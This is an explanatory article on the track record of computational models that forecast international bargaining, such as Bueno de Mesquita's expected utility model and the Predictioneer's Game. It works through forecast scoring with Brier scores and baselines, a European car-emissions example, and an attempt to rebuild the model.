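# The track record of computational models that predict how other governments will bargain

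## What these models try to predict, and how predictions are scored

Computational models of international bargaining predict what other governments will accept, refuse or fight over. Governments and scholars have used them since around 1980. Some solve equations from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. Others pool the probability estimates of many human forecasters, and the newest are large language models, which learn to write text by training on huge collections of it. Researchers have published many accuracy figures for these models, but the figures are hard to compare because the studies covered different kinds of predictions and used different scoring rules.

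### The terms, the event and the intention

Suppose two governments are negotiating over how many troops one of them may keep near their common border. An adviser could use a model to predict the terms of a deal, in this case the number of troops. Modelers usually express such a prediction as a point on a scale, with 0 for one side's demand and 100 for the other's. The adviser could also use a model to predict whether an event will happen by a given date, such as whether the two governments will sign by June 30. A third kind of prediction is about what a leader intends, such as whether the other side's president means to attack if the talks fail.

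Predictions about the number and the signing can be checked against later events. For this reason, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, uses dated events in its forecasting contests. The competition website HeroX described the questions in one contest as concerning "specific, objectively verifiable geopolitical events" with deadlines and locations. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analyzed an earlier contest, which included the question whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by September 30, 2011. Predictions about intentions can rarely be checked this way. If the president signs, nobody learns whether an attack would have followed a breakdown, except perhaps historians decades later.

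Skill at one of these tasks does not carry over to the others. A model can predict the troop number to within a few points but fail to predict when the parties will agree. Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt (2011), in *Racing Horses*, complain that some leading forecasters in international relations are "off on time" in this sense. A forecaster who knows nothing about this particular president can still score well by putting the chance of war at 5%, because most such disputes end peacefully. Another may correctly judge that the president is ready to attack but wrongly predict war, because the other side gives way first.

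### Three families of method

Bargaining models are the oldest of the three families. An analyst, usually with help from experts on the country or issue, lists everyone with a stake in a dispute and estimates a few numbers for each party: its position (what it is asking for), its capability (the influence it could exert if it tried its hardest) and the issue's salience (how high a priority it is for the party). Equations then turn these numbers into a predicted outcome. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita built the best-known examples. In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011), he says they are meant to predict whether complex negotiations or potentially coercive situations end in agreement, breakdown or the use of force. He does not expect them to work where market forces alone decide the result. His models use the position a party states or the analyst infers from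 its conduct, which is not necessarily the outcome the party would like best.

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions about the future with probabilities, and the organizers rank them once the outcomes are known. Entrants may work alone, work in teams, or bet against each other in a prediction market. Most of the computing happens at the end, when an algorithm combines hundreds of individual estimates into a single forecast. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) presents the format as a way to compare the track records of people with clashing views. For example, people who favor a tough line and people who favor concessions must both assign probabilities to what will happen.

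Researchers use language models in two ways. In a simulation, they instruct the model to act as a government or its leader, describe a crisis to it and record what it chooses to do. In a forecasting study, they ask the model for the probability of a real event, as they would ask a human entrant in a tournament. ForecastBench, a public ranking of AI forecasters that also includes human ones, uses the second method. Researchers can score a forecast against what happened, but an invented crisis has no real outcome, so those who want to score a simulation need another standard, such as the choices of human players.

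### Why intentions are hard to predict

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives the standard account of the difficulty. War costs both sides something, so there should be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting, and Fearon asks what stops rational leaders from finding it. In his example, two states must divide $100, and a war costs each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, each expects to get $30 from fighting ($50 minus the $20 cost), so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. If both are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. With these costs, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140%.

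Two fully rational leaders with the same information should arrive at the same odds of winning, so if both are optimistic, at least one of them must know something the other does not. That could be a new weapon, a battle plan, the public's patience for a long war, or an ally's private promise. Leaders who agree about the odds can still misjudge how much the other side is willing to suffer. In Fearon's model of this problem, one state seizes part of a disputed territory, and its rival must then accept the loss or fight. If the first state knew how much its rival would give up without fighting, it would take that much and stop. Because it doesn't know, it must weigh the larger gain from seizing more against the higher risk of war. Unless the first state's own costs of war are large, its best choice under very broad conditions carries some risk of war.

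Fearon argues that governments have good reasons to mislead each other about what they would do in a crisis. In 1914, German leaders could have asked their British and Russian counterparts what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia, and a believable answer might have prevented the war. But a government that wants concessions gains by exaggerating its willingness to fight, and its threats sound much the same whether or not it means them. A government may also conceal its military capabilities to avoid exposing a weakness or losing the advantage of a first strike, and some hide their readiness for war to avoid looking like the aggressor.

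This is a problem for modelers, because a model needs data on capability and the willingness to fight. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that if war requires the adversaries to be uncertain, and researchers know no more than the adversaries do, then researchers may learn to predict which states will get into crises but will do little better than chance at predicting which crises become wars. Gartzke compares the situation to poker, which stops being a game once everyone can see the cards.

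Gartzke's argument is a deduction, and it leaves some room for prediction. It is weaker when an intelligence service has read the other side's cables, and he doesn't specify how much uncertainty it takes to cause a war. It also has little bearing on the terms of a negotiation among parties who aren't considering fighting. Fearon also describes a route to war that doesn't depend on secrets. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now. In that case, even someone who knew exactly what a leader wants today would not know what that leader will want in ten years.

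### Forecasts that can be scored

Nobody can score a forecast unless some outcomes would count against it. Before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, when US-backed Cuban exiles tried to overthrow Fidel Castro, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) recounts that they told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance." The officer who wrote the report later said he had expected readers to take this to mean "not too good." Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on context. They add that forecasters who seem to have been wrong have two standard defenses, that the event almost happened or that it eventually will.

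A forecast without a deadline is also hard to score. Samuel Huntington wrote in 1993 that violence between Russians and Ukrainians was unlikely if civilization was what counted. Gleditsch (2022), in *One without the Other?*, admires Huntington for predicting in advance and thinks the larger theory is wrong, but notes that a defender could still call the forecast correct for its time. Thomas Scherer's review of forecasting methods for fp21, *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, contrasts the question "What's going to happen in the Russo-Ukrainian war?", which has no answer that anyone could mark right or wrong, with the question of whether the war would kill more than 100,000 people in 2024. Answers to the second question can be scored, at least if the parties agree on a source for the count.

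### Hit rate and mean absolute error

The hit rate, the share of predictions that count as correct, is easy to understand but also easy to inflate. If 90 of 100 crises end without war, someone who predicts "no war" every time has a hit rate of 90% but has detected none of the ten wars. Weather forecasting had this problem in 1884, when Lieutenant John Finley of the US Army issued 2,803 tornado forecasts and claimed that between 95.6% and 98.6% were accurate. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, he would have been right 98.2% of the time by always forecasting no tornado.

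A hit rate also depends on how close a prediction must be to the actual outcome to count as a hit. The CIA's often-quoted figure of about 90% for Bueno de Mesquita's first model is a hit rate, but he concedes that most of the published assessments are not explicit about how they measured accuracy.

For the terms of a deal, mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual outcomes, is more informative. If a model predicts 40 and the parties settle at 55, the error is 15. If it predicts 70 in the next case and they settle at 65, the error is 5, and the mean is 10. The mean is hard to interpret without knowing the scale, since 10 points may be a minor difference in one dispute and the entire disagreement in another. Brandt and colleagues object that a single predicted point also doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. One model may predict 50 because the evidence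 strongly favors it, and another because outcomes from 10 to 90 seem equally likely, but the two predictions look the same until the outcomes are known.

### Brier score and calibration

The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, devised by Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In its common form, it is the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If ten of 100 crises end in war, a forecaster who gives each crisis a 10% chance of war scores 0.01 on each of the 90 peaceful ones and 0.81 on each of the ten wars, for an average of 0.09. A forecaster who gives every crisis a 0% chance scores 0.10, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

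The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Mean absolute error lacks this property when the outcome is yes or no. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, shows that a forecaster scored that way does best by rounding every probability to 0 or 1. In the example, a 0% forecast of war has a mean absolute error of 0.10, lower than the 0.18 for the honest 10% forecast.

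Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 10% of the events to which she gives a 10% chance will happen. The constant 10% forecast is perfectly calibrated in these 100 crises, but it does not distinguish dangerous crises from harmless ones. A forecaster who gave 20 of the crises a 40% chance of war and the other 80 a 2.5% chance would be just as well calibrated if eight of the 20 and two of the 80 ended in war. Her forecasts would be more useful because they would show her government which crises were more likely to end in war.

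| Forecast for the 100 crises | Hit rate, counting anything above 50% as "war" | Mean absolute error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No war" every time | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% every time | 90% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 40% for 20 crises, 2.5% for 80 | 90% | 0.135 | 0.0675 |

All three have the same hit rate, and mean absolute error ranks the least informative forecast first. *How to measure metacognition*, a review of ways to measure how well people judge their own accuracy, gives a formula that explains the last column. The Brier score equals the variability of the outcomes, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for how far the forecasts spread out. In the example, the variability of the outcomes adds 0.09 to every score. The better forecaster has no penalty and a credit of 0.0225. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) notes that good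 calibration alone does not show how useful forecasts are, and that the most useful ones are generally close to 0 or 1.

Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, including both "war" and "no war", so it runs from 0 to 2. Some tournaments still use that version. In an example from Mellers and colleagues, a forecaster who puts 75% on the outcome that occurs scores 0.125. On the 0-to-1 scale, the same forecast scores 0.0625. A reader who overlooks the difference will think one of two equally accurate groups of forecasters is twice as bad as the other.

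Brier scores from different sets of questions are also hard to compare. Kučinskas and colleagues report a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.086 on ForecastBench for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The constant 10% forecast scores nearly as well, at 0.09, only because the invented crises so often end the same way.

### Baselines

A score therefore needs a baseline, a simple rule that the model must beat to be worth using. One such rule is to predict that nothing will change. Weather forecasters use the frequency of rain in past years. For the terms of a deal, the baseline can be the weighted mean, which is the average of all positions, each weighted by the party's capability times its salience. The better forecaster in the table has a Brier score of 0.0675, and we learn more about her skill by knowing that this is a quarter lower than the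 score of the constant 10% forecast.

The choice of baseline can make a model look better than it is. Random guessing is too easy to beat when nine crises in ten end peacefully. A rule that uses the exact frequency of war in the test cases is slightly too hard to beat, because nobody knew that frequency beforehand. Brier gives an example in which it rains on three days out of ten. On his scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, always forecasting a 30% chance of rain scores 0.42, while relying on an older estimate of 20% would have scored 0.44. Bueno de Mesquita argues that models should also be compared with the experts themselves, since governments mostly rely on them. That seems right for a practical decision, though a model can beat the experts and still lose to a simple average.

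A small difference in accuracy between two models may be due to chance. Brandt and colleagues criticize political scientists for picking the best model by its percentage of correct predictions without considering how uncertain those percentages are. When only ten of 100 cases are wars, one or two lucky predictions can reverse a ranking.

### Advance forecasts and retrospective tests

All these scores assume that the forecaster did not know the outcome. That is certain for an advance forecast, which is recorded before the outcome is known, but not for a retrospective test, in which researchers run the model on past events. Gleditsch calls claims of foresight made only afterward "post-dictions," and cites people who said, once the Taliban had seized control, that the fall of the Afghan government had been predictable. People fit their explanations to the known facts, often in good faith, and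 then judge their own accuracy.

Hindsight can affect a bargaining model's predictions of past cases without anyone cheating. The modeler may adjust the equations until they reproduce the known outcomes. An expert who estimates years later how strongly a government felt about an issue knows who prevailed, and may remember the winner as more powerful than it seemed at the time. A language model's training data may include the outcome. Researchers can guard against the first problem by building the model on some years and testing it on later ones, but this would not remove hindsight from the experts' estimates. Brandt and colleagues describe a conflict-warning project funded by the US Defense Department that took this approach, using data from 1998 to 2004 to predict 2005 and 2006.

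Advance forecasts accumulate slowly, and a forecaster who publishes only the successes can make a poor record look good. Forecasts can also change what happens. A government that hears a warning of war may offer a concession that prevents it, and a sound warning then counts as a miss. Retrospective tests can supply hundreds of cases at once and test several models on the same data. They are better suited to ranking models than to estimating how often any of them will be right about future crises.

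## How a bargaining model turns expert estimates into a forecast

In an example that Bueno de Mesquita published in 1994, ten European countries had to decide when emission standards for medium-sized cars should take effect. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Luxembourg wanted the standards within four years. Belgium, Greece and Ireland preferred seven years, and Britain, France and Italy wanted ten. The ten countries settled on eight years and ten months.

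In 2011, Scholz, Calbert and Smith of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation reprinted the input data in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*. They were trying to reconstruct Bueno de Mesquita's expected utility model, which was his first forecasting model and the one the CIA used. The last column below gives each country's weight, which is its capability multiplied by its salience.

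| Country | Capability | Position (years) | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.16 | 4 | 80 | 12.8 |
| Netherlands | 0.08 | 4 | 80 | 6.4 |
| Denmark | 0.05 | 4 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Luxembourg | 0.03 | 4 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Greece | 0.08 | 7 | 70 | 5.6 |
| Belgium | 0.08 | 7 | 40 | 3.2 |
| Ireland | 0.05 | 7 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Britain | 0.16 | 10 | 90 | 14.4 |
| France | 0.16 | 10 | 60 | 9.6 |
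| Italy | 0.16 | 10 | 60 | 9.6 |

### Where the estimates come from

Positions were easy to put on a scale in this case because the countries were arguing about a number of years, but many disputes have no natural unit. Before the 2015 climate talks, Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues had to place 13 issues, including the legal form of countries' obligations, on scales from 0 to 100 (*Predicting Paris*, 2016). An analyst who does this assumes that the step from 20 to 40 is politically as large as the step from 60 to 80.

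The researchers estimated the positions of 16 countries and blocs by reading 185 negotiating documents and interviewing negotiators. They judged salience partly by how often and how strongly a party spoke about an issue. For capability, they used two sets of scores, one from a team of negotiators and one from members of their own group, and the two sets agreed closely. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but negotiators and scholars who follow the same talks may share the same mistakes.

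In a body that votes, analysts can calculate capability from the voting rules. Dijkstra, Van Assen and Stokman (2008), in *Outcomes of Collective Decisions With Externalities Predicted*, did this for the European Union with the Shapley-Shubik index. To compute it, analysts take every order in which members could join a coalition and count how often each member's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Every order counts equally, even if it puts governments that want opposite things in the same coalition.

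### The weighted mean and the weighted median

The simplest forecast is the weighted mean:

weighted mean = Σ *c*ᵢ*s*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ÷ Σ *c*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

Here *c*ᵢ is the capability of party *i*, *s*ᵢ its salience and *x*ᵢ its position, and Σ means the sum over all parties. In the car dispute, the weights are 24.8 for the four-year group, 9.3 for the seven-year group and 33.6 for the ten-year group, a total of 67.7. The weighted mean is (4 × 24.8 + 7 × 9.3 + 10 × 33.6) ÷ 67.7, or 7.4 years.

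To find the weighted median, an analyst adds up the weights from one end of the scale until they pass half the total, here 33.85. The four-year group's weight falls short, but adding the seven-year group brings the sum to 34.1, so the median is seven years. The economist Duncan Black's work on committees supports using the median. If every member votes for the nearer of two proposals, the median position beats any rival in a head-to-head vote. In this example, seven years would beat ten by 34.1 to 33.6.

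With a margin that thin, a small error in one estimate can change the forecast substantially. Suppose an expert had rated the issue's salience for Greece at 60 instead of 70. Greece's weight would fall from 5.6 to 4.8, and the first two groups would have 33.3 of a total of 66.9, just under half. The median would jump from 7 to 10 years, although Greece wants seven. The mean would stay at 7.4. The median switches at a salience of about 64, and experts probably can't reliably tell a 63 from a 65.

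### Bargaining without threats

A weighted mean looks like mere arithmetic, but game theory offers a justification for it. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for what rational bargainers will agree on. Schneider, Finke and Bailer, in *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, state it for any number of parties. The predicted outcome *O* is the one that maximizes the product

(*u*₁(*O*) − *u*₁(*D*)) × (*u*₂(*O*) − *u*₂(*D*)) × … × (*u*ₙ(*O*) − *u*ₙ(*D*))

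where *u*ᵢ(*O*) is how much party *i* values the outcome and *u*ᵢ(*D*) is what it would have if talks failed. In Fearon's example of two states dividing $100, with war costing each of them $20, even odds of victory make war worth $30 to each. The product is then largest when each state gets $50. If the first state has a 60% chance of winning, war is worth $40 to it and $20 to its rival, and the Nash solution gives it $60.

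A second version uses each party's capability as the exponent on its term, so stronger parties count for more. With even odds again, a state with twice its rival's capability would get about $57. Schneider and colleagues distinguish this from two other ways power can enter the formula: through the salience a party attaches to the issue, and through what it can fall back on if there is no deal. They trace the last idea to Thomas Schelling, who argued that a negotiator whose ability to concede is limited can do better than one who is free to concede. For example, a president whose parliament would reject a bad treaty has a believable reason to refuse it.

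According to Dijkstra and colleagues, Christopher Achen showed in 2006 that the weighted mean approximates the Nash solution when all parties are risk averse and find failure to agree very unattractive. Suppose a party values an outcome at distance *d* from its position at *K* − *d*² more than a breakdown, where *K* is very large. The Nash solution maximizes the weighted product of these gains, which is the same as maximizing the weighted sum of their logarithms. Each logarithm is roughly log *K* − *d*²/*K*, so the weighted mean, which minimizes the weighted sum of squared distances, is approximately the best outcome. If one party would do well enough without a deal, the approximation fails, and the mean predicts a compromise that this party has no reason to accept.

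The Nash rule, applied to one issue at a time, also ignores trades between issues. Frans Stokman, a sociologist at the University of Groningen, built a model of such trades with a colleague in 1994. It starts from the weighted mean on every issue and then looks for pairs of parties that could both gain by swapping concessions. Party *n* values a set of outcomes at

*U*ₙ = −Σ *s*ₙₘ |*x*ₙₘ − *O*ₘ|

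where *x*ₙₘ is its position on issue *m*, *s*ₙₘ its salience there and *O*ₘ the expected outcome. Each point of distance costs it more on issues it cares about.

Suppose two neighboring governments are discussing troop numbers and border trade. The first has a salience of 0.2 on troops and 0.8 on trade, and the second has the reverse. If the first gives way on troops and moves the expected outcome there by 10 points, it loses 2 units of utility and the second gains 8. If the second makes an equal concession on trade, each ends up 6 units ahead. In general, a swap benefits both governments if they start on opposite sides of the expected outcome on both issues and the ratio of the two shifts lies between their salience ratios.

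In the original model, the program ranks all such swaps by the gain they bring and carries out the best one. It then removes any remaining swap in which either partner would concede on the same issue again, and repeats these steps until no swaps are left. The forecast is the weighted mean of the new positions. Sprinz and colleagues used a version with several rounds, in which a swap binds both partners and neither may later make a deal that hurts the other.

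The program sets the terms of every swap so that both partners gain equally. This requires comparing how much two governments value a concession, and Sprinz and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are theoretically problematic. They defend the assumption of equal gains partly by citing laboratory bargaining games, in which people tend toward equal payoffs. They also say other exchange rates can lead to deadlock, where no swap is the first choice of both parties to it.

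Swaps also affect parties outside them. An earlier study of European Union decisions found that the predicted swaps did bystanders about twice as much harm as good, a problem in a body that tries to decide by consensus. Dijkstra and colleagues therefore wrote a version of the model that forbids swaps that leave any bystander worse off. Its forecasts differed from the weighted mean on only eight of 148 issues, because harmless swaps were rare.

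### Challenge, yield or compromise

The car dispute, as the data describe it, had only one issue, so the countries had nothing to trade. They could still put pressure on each other, which is what the expected utility model describes. In each round, every party considers whether to challenge each of the others, that is, to demand that the other adopt its position. For party *i* facing party *j*, the value of a challenge is

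*E*(challenge) = *s*ⱼ[*P* × *U*(win) + (1 − *P*) × *U*(lose)] + (1 − *s*ⱼ) × *U*(win)

The salience *s*ⱼ, now on a scale from 0 to 1, serves as the probability that *j* will resist, so a party that cares little about the issue will probably give in without a contest. *P* is the probability that *i* wins if *j* resists. *U*(win) is the value to *i* of bringing *j* over to its position, and *U*(lose) is the value to *i* of having to adopt *j*'s.

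If *i* leaves *j* alone, *j* may stay where it is or move toward the weighted median on its own:

*E*(no challenge) = *Q* × *U*(same) + (1 − *Q*) × [*T* × *U*(better) + (1 − *T*) × *U*(worse)]

*Q* is the probability that *j* stays put. *T* is 1 if a move to the median would bring *j* closer to what *i* wants and 0 if it would take *j* further away. *U*(same), *U*(better) and *U*(worse) are the values *i* places on these outcomes. Party *i* challenges if the first expression is larger than the second.

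*P* depends on the other parties, each of which backs whichever side is closer to its own position. Its support counts in proportion to its weight and to how much closer that side is:

*P* = support for *i* ÷ (support for *i* + support for *j*)

where each party *k* contributes *c*ₖ*s*ₖ × | |*x*ₖ − *x*ⱼ| − |*x*ₖ − *x*ᵢ| | to the side it prefers. When Britain, at ten years, challenges Germany, at four, the ten-year group backs Britain and the four-year group backs Germany. The seven-year countries are equally far from both and don't count. Britain's chance of winning is 33.6 ÷ (33.6 + 24.8), or 57.5%.

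Scholz and colleagues pieced together the values from several of Bueno de Mesquita's papers. If *d* is the distance between the two positions as a share of the whole range, then

*U*(win) = 2 − 4(0.5 − 0.5*d*)ʳ

*U*(lose) = 2 − 4(0.5 + 0.5*d*)ʳ

*U*(same) = 2 − 4(0.5)ʳ

The exponent *r* stands for the party's attitude to risk. On the first pass it is 1, which reduces the three values to 2*d*, −2*d* and 0. Britain and Germany are at opposite ends of the scale, so *d* is 1, and Britain could gain or lose 2 units.

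With Germany's salience at 0.8, challenging Germany is worth 0.8 × (0.575 × 2 − 0.425 × 2) + 0.2 × 2, or about 0.64, to Britain. The same formula gives −0.07 for a German challenge to Britain. If *Q* is 1, doing nothing is worth 0, so Britain prefers to challenge Germany, while Germany prefers to do nothing.

The model then sorts every pair into one of four situations:

- If both parties expect to gain from a challenge, they clash, and the outcome is uncertain.
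- If one expects to gain more than the other expects to lose, they compromise, and the weaker one moves part of the way.
- If the weaker party's expected loss is the larger of the two, it gives in completely.
- If neither expects to gain, nobody moves.

Britain and Germany are in the second situation. Under the compromise rule, Germany moves by the gap between their positions times the ratio of its expected loss to Britain's expected gain. That is 6 years × 0.07/0.64, or about eight months, so Germany would now ask for a delay of 4.67 years.

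France has the same position and capability as Britain, but its salience is only 60. Germany therefore expects a 40% chance that France will give in without a contest, and its expected value from challenging France is +0.62. Germany and France each expect to gain from challenging the other, so the model predicts a clash. The difference between a German concession and a clash comes entirely from an expert's estimate of how much France and Britain cared.

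After the first pass, the program adjusts *r* for each party. It adds up what the others expect to gain by challenging that party and compares the sum with the highest and lowest sums in the group. If rivals expect to gain little, the program classes the party as secure and cautious and gives it an *r* of up to 2. Parties whose rivals expect to gain more are classed as risk takers, with an *r* as low as 0.5. The program then recalculates all the values. A party with several offers accepts the one its rivals can best enforce or, if the offers are equally enforceable, the one that requires the smallest move. The parties all shift position, and the next round begins.

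In the car case, Bueno de Mesquita reported a forecast of 8.35 years, rising to 9.05 if the countries were willing to prolong the talks a little.

| Forecast | Years | Error in years | Error as a share of the 4-to-10 range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted median | 7.0 | 1.8 | 31% |
| Weighted mean | 7.4 | 1.4 | 24% |
| Expected utility model | 8.35 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Expected utility model, longer talks | 9.05 | 0.2 | 4% |

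The model did much better than the simple averages here, but this is one case that the model's inventor chose as an illustration and published after the outcome was known. In larger tests on European Union decisions, the weighted mean predicted better than the expected utility model.

### The attempt to rebuild the model

Scholz and colleagues partly reconstructed the formulas above. They found no single publication that described the whole model, and the papers they combined used conflicting notation and contained what they considered errors. In one equation, for example, they believed that a subscript was wrong and that the formula would sometimes require a fractional power of a negative number. They corrected that equation and several others.

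They then compared their results with three graphs in the 1994 publication. Each graph sorts one country's disputes with the others into four quadrants, according to which side expects to gain. For Belgium and France, every country was in the same quadrant in their results as in the published graph. The published graph for the Netherlands did not match their results for that country. It did match their results for Luxembourg, which also wanted four years, and they concluded that the published graph was wrong.

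Scholz and colleagues put the probability of such a match by luck at about four in a million per graph, the chance of getting nine countries right by guessing randomly among four quadrants. This figure overstates the evidence. Two of the nine other countries on the graphs for Belgium and France, and three on the third graph, share the position of the country whose view the graph shows, so they sit at zero and are in no quadrant. The remaining countries are not independent. France and Italy, for instance, have identical inputs and will always land together. The standard is also loose, since landing in the right quadrant requires only the correct signs.

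The results match less closely in years. Their first-round median of 8.4 is close to the published 8.35. Bueno de Mesquita reported that the forecast settled at 9.05 in the second round, but theirs was 9.9 in that round and did not settle in later ones.

| Round | Median position (years) | Mean position (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
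| 5 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 7 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

An analyst who stopped after four rounds would have thought the model's median had converged on 9.9, but two rounds later it was 7.4. Scholz and colleagues saw nothing in the procedure that would make it converge. The means are steadier, but they hardly differ from 7.4, the simple average from the original table. In this reconstruction, the challenges and concessions therefore improve on that average only if the analyst uses the median and stops at a favorable round.

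The results also depend heavily on *Q*, the probability that an unchallenged rival will keep its position. Scholz and colleagues matched the 1994 graphs with a *Q* of 1. Bueno de Mesquita had used 1 in a 1985 paper but 0.5 in 1986 and 2009, and most of his other papers didn't state a value. His 2011 article gives 0.5 as the value to use when there is no independent estimate. When Scholz and colleagues tried 0.5, Greece and Belgium moved to different quadrants on the Dutch graph.

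The dispute between Britain and Germany shows how this happens. The median is 7, so if Germany moved there on its own, Britain would benefit without doing anything. The reconstructed formula puts that improvement at 1.5. With a *Q* of 0.5, Britain can expect 0.75 from doing nothing, which is more than the 0.64 it expects from a challenge. Germany doesn't want to challenge either, so the prediction changes from a German concession to a stalemate.

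The reconstruction did worse on a second published example, from 1997. With either value of *Q*, it gave "wildly different results" from those in print, although the 1994 and 1997 papers seemed to describe the same model. Either the reconstruction is wrong in some way that the car example doesn't reveal, or the published descriptions leave something out. Scholz and colleagues could not tell which and judged it premature to build on the model. They repeated their concerns about sensitivity and convergence in the journal version of the paper.

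### The Predictioneer's Game

By then Bueno de Mesquita had moved on to a new model, the Predictioneer's Game, which keeps the three original inputs and adds resolve. A higher score means less resolve. A party with a score of 0 will accept no compromise, and a party with a score of 100 wants an agreement so badly that it will accept any terms. Unlike the old model, the new one can also use the outcome a party would like best as that party's position, if the analyst knows what that outcome is. Sprinz's slides for a university course, *The Predictioneer's Game* (2024), list a fifth input, whether a party has a formal veto.

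The larger change is that parties are now unsure what kind of opponent they face. Each party is either a hawk, which would rather coerce a rival than compromise even if it suffers losses by doing so, or a dove, which would rather compromise. Each is also either retaliatory, meaning it fights back when coerced, or pacific, meaning it gives in. This makes four types of party, so a pair of parties has 16 possible combinations.

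The model treats the negotiation as a set of two-party games, one for each ordered pair of parties, since it may matter who moves first. With ten countries, each round has 90 games. Party A starts by making a proposal or staying silent. If A makes a proposal, B accepts it or makes a counterproposal. A can then offer a compromise or try to coerce B. If A offers a compromise, B can negotiate or try to coerce A. The target of coercion must give in or retaliate, and retaliation leads to a damaging clash.

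What A does depends on what it believes about B. Its expected value from coercion is

*E*(coerce) = *R* × (*N* − *α* − *φ*) + (1 − *R*) × (*W* − *φ*)

Here *R* is A's estimate of the probability that B will retaliate, and *W* is the value to A of B's surrender. *N* is the average value to A of the two sides' demands, weighted by each side's chance of prevailing. A loses *φ* by making a threat, and a further *α* if B resists. Suppose that *W* is 1, *N* is 0.5, *φ* is 0.1 and *α* is 0.2, and that A can be sure of a compromise worth 0.5. If A puts the probability of retaliation at 50%, coercion is worth 0.55 and A will try it. At 80%, it is worth only 0.34, and A will compromise.

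Every party starts by giving even odds to each possibility and revises its beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose hawks would use coercion in 80% of such situations and doves in 20%. After B coerces someone, the probability that it is a hawk rises from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

The program looks for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of strategies in which every party does the best it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the others' strategies by Bayes's rule.

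The program uses resolve to determine which proposals are credible. A proposal is credible if the target would give in to coercion, or if the proposed move, as a percentage of the range, is smaller than the target's resolve score. A party with a score of 20 will ignore a proposal to move by 30% of the range unless it would give in to coercion. Each party then shifts to the weighted mean of the credible proposals it received. All the inputs, including capability and salience, can change from one round to the next.

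In the 2011 version, the game stops when the model projects that the parties' combined payoffs, or their combined utility including their stakes in other parties' disputes, will fall in the next round. Sprinz and colleagues describe a later version in which the game also stops when a party with a veto prefers to end the talks. To produce the forecast, the program takes the weighted mean of credible proposals in the final round and averages it with the means from the rounds just before and after.

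Bueno de Mesquita acknowledges some of the model's shortcuts. Parties look only one round ahead, because nobody in a real negotiation knows how many rounds there will be. The model analyzes parties in pairs because solving for all possible groups at once is, he writes, "all but insurmountable." He calls the stopping conditions arbitrary. When he removed the parties' uncertainty about each other's types, the forecasts became less accurate, which suggests that including this uncertainty improves them.

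The model contains less about hidden intentions than the words "hawk" and "dove" suggest. It assumes that all parties know each other's position, capability, salience and resolve score. They are uncertain only about how the others judge the costs of a clash, and on this they all start from the same even odds. An intelligence service with good reason to think an adversary was bluffing could express this only indirectly, through the resolve score. Bueno de Mesquita notes that a declared refusal to compromise may be a bluff to extract larger concessions, so the analyst still has to decide whether to believe it.

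### Undisclosed code and uncertain inputs

Bueno de Mesquita never published the code of the expected utility model. He told the *New York Times* in 2009 that it belonged to his former firm, but that his papers described the mathematics well enough for others to build something close to it. Scholz and colleagues quote this remark and say that their match with the 1994 graphs supports it. Their failure to match the 1997 example suggests otherwise, and a close copy is not enough if changing one parameter can turn a concession into a stalemate. Scholz and colleagues also say that he had not described in the open literature how he interviews experts and turns their answers into numbers, which may matter as much as the equations.

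Bueno de Mesquita offered software for the Predictioneer's Game on a website, with a basic version for anyone and a fuller one for classes and academic research. Other scholars could therefore run the model on their own data and score its forecasts. They could not fully check how the model produced those forecasts, because the article leaves out many of the rules that estimate costs and update the inputs. He says other people's rules would probably be as sensible as his and invites them to vary the rules and see what happens, but that is difficult without knowing the original rules.

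Others have since built models that anyone can inspect. KAPSARC (2015), a Saudi energy research center, released free, open-source software for bargaining models with a single scale. *Analyzing Coalitions in China's Policy Formulation* (2016) used it to study the reform of China's state-owned energy companies, with a model similar to the expected utility model. *Agents in Conflict*, a dissertation, built variants of the expected utility model with different theories of how leaders decide, to allow their results to be compared. These programs let users see which assumptions drive a forecast. But Bueno de Mesquita's accuracy claims are based on his own versions, so they don't establish how accurate these similar programs are.

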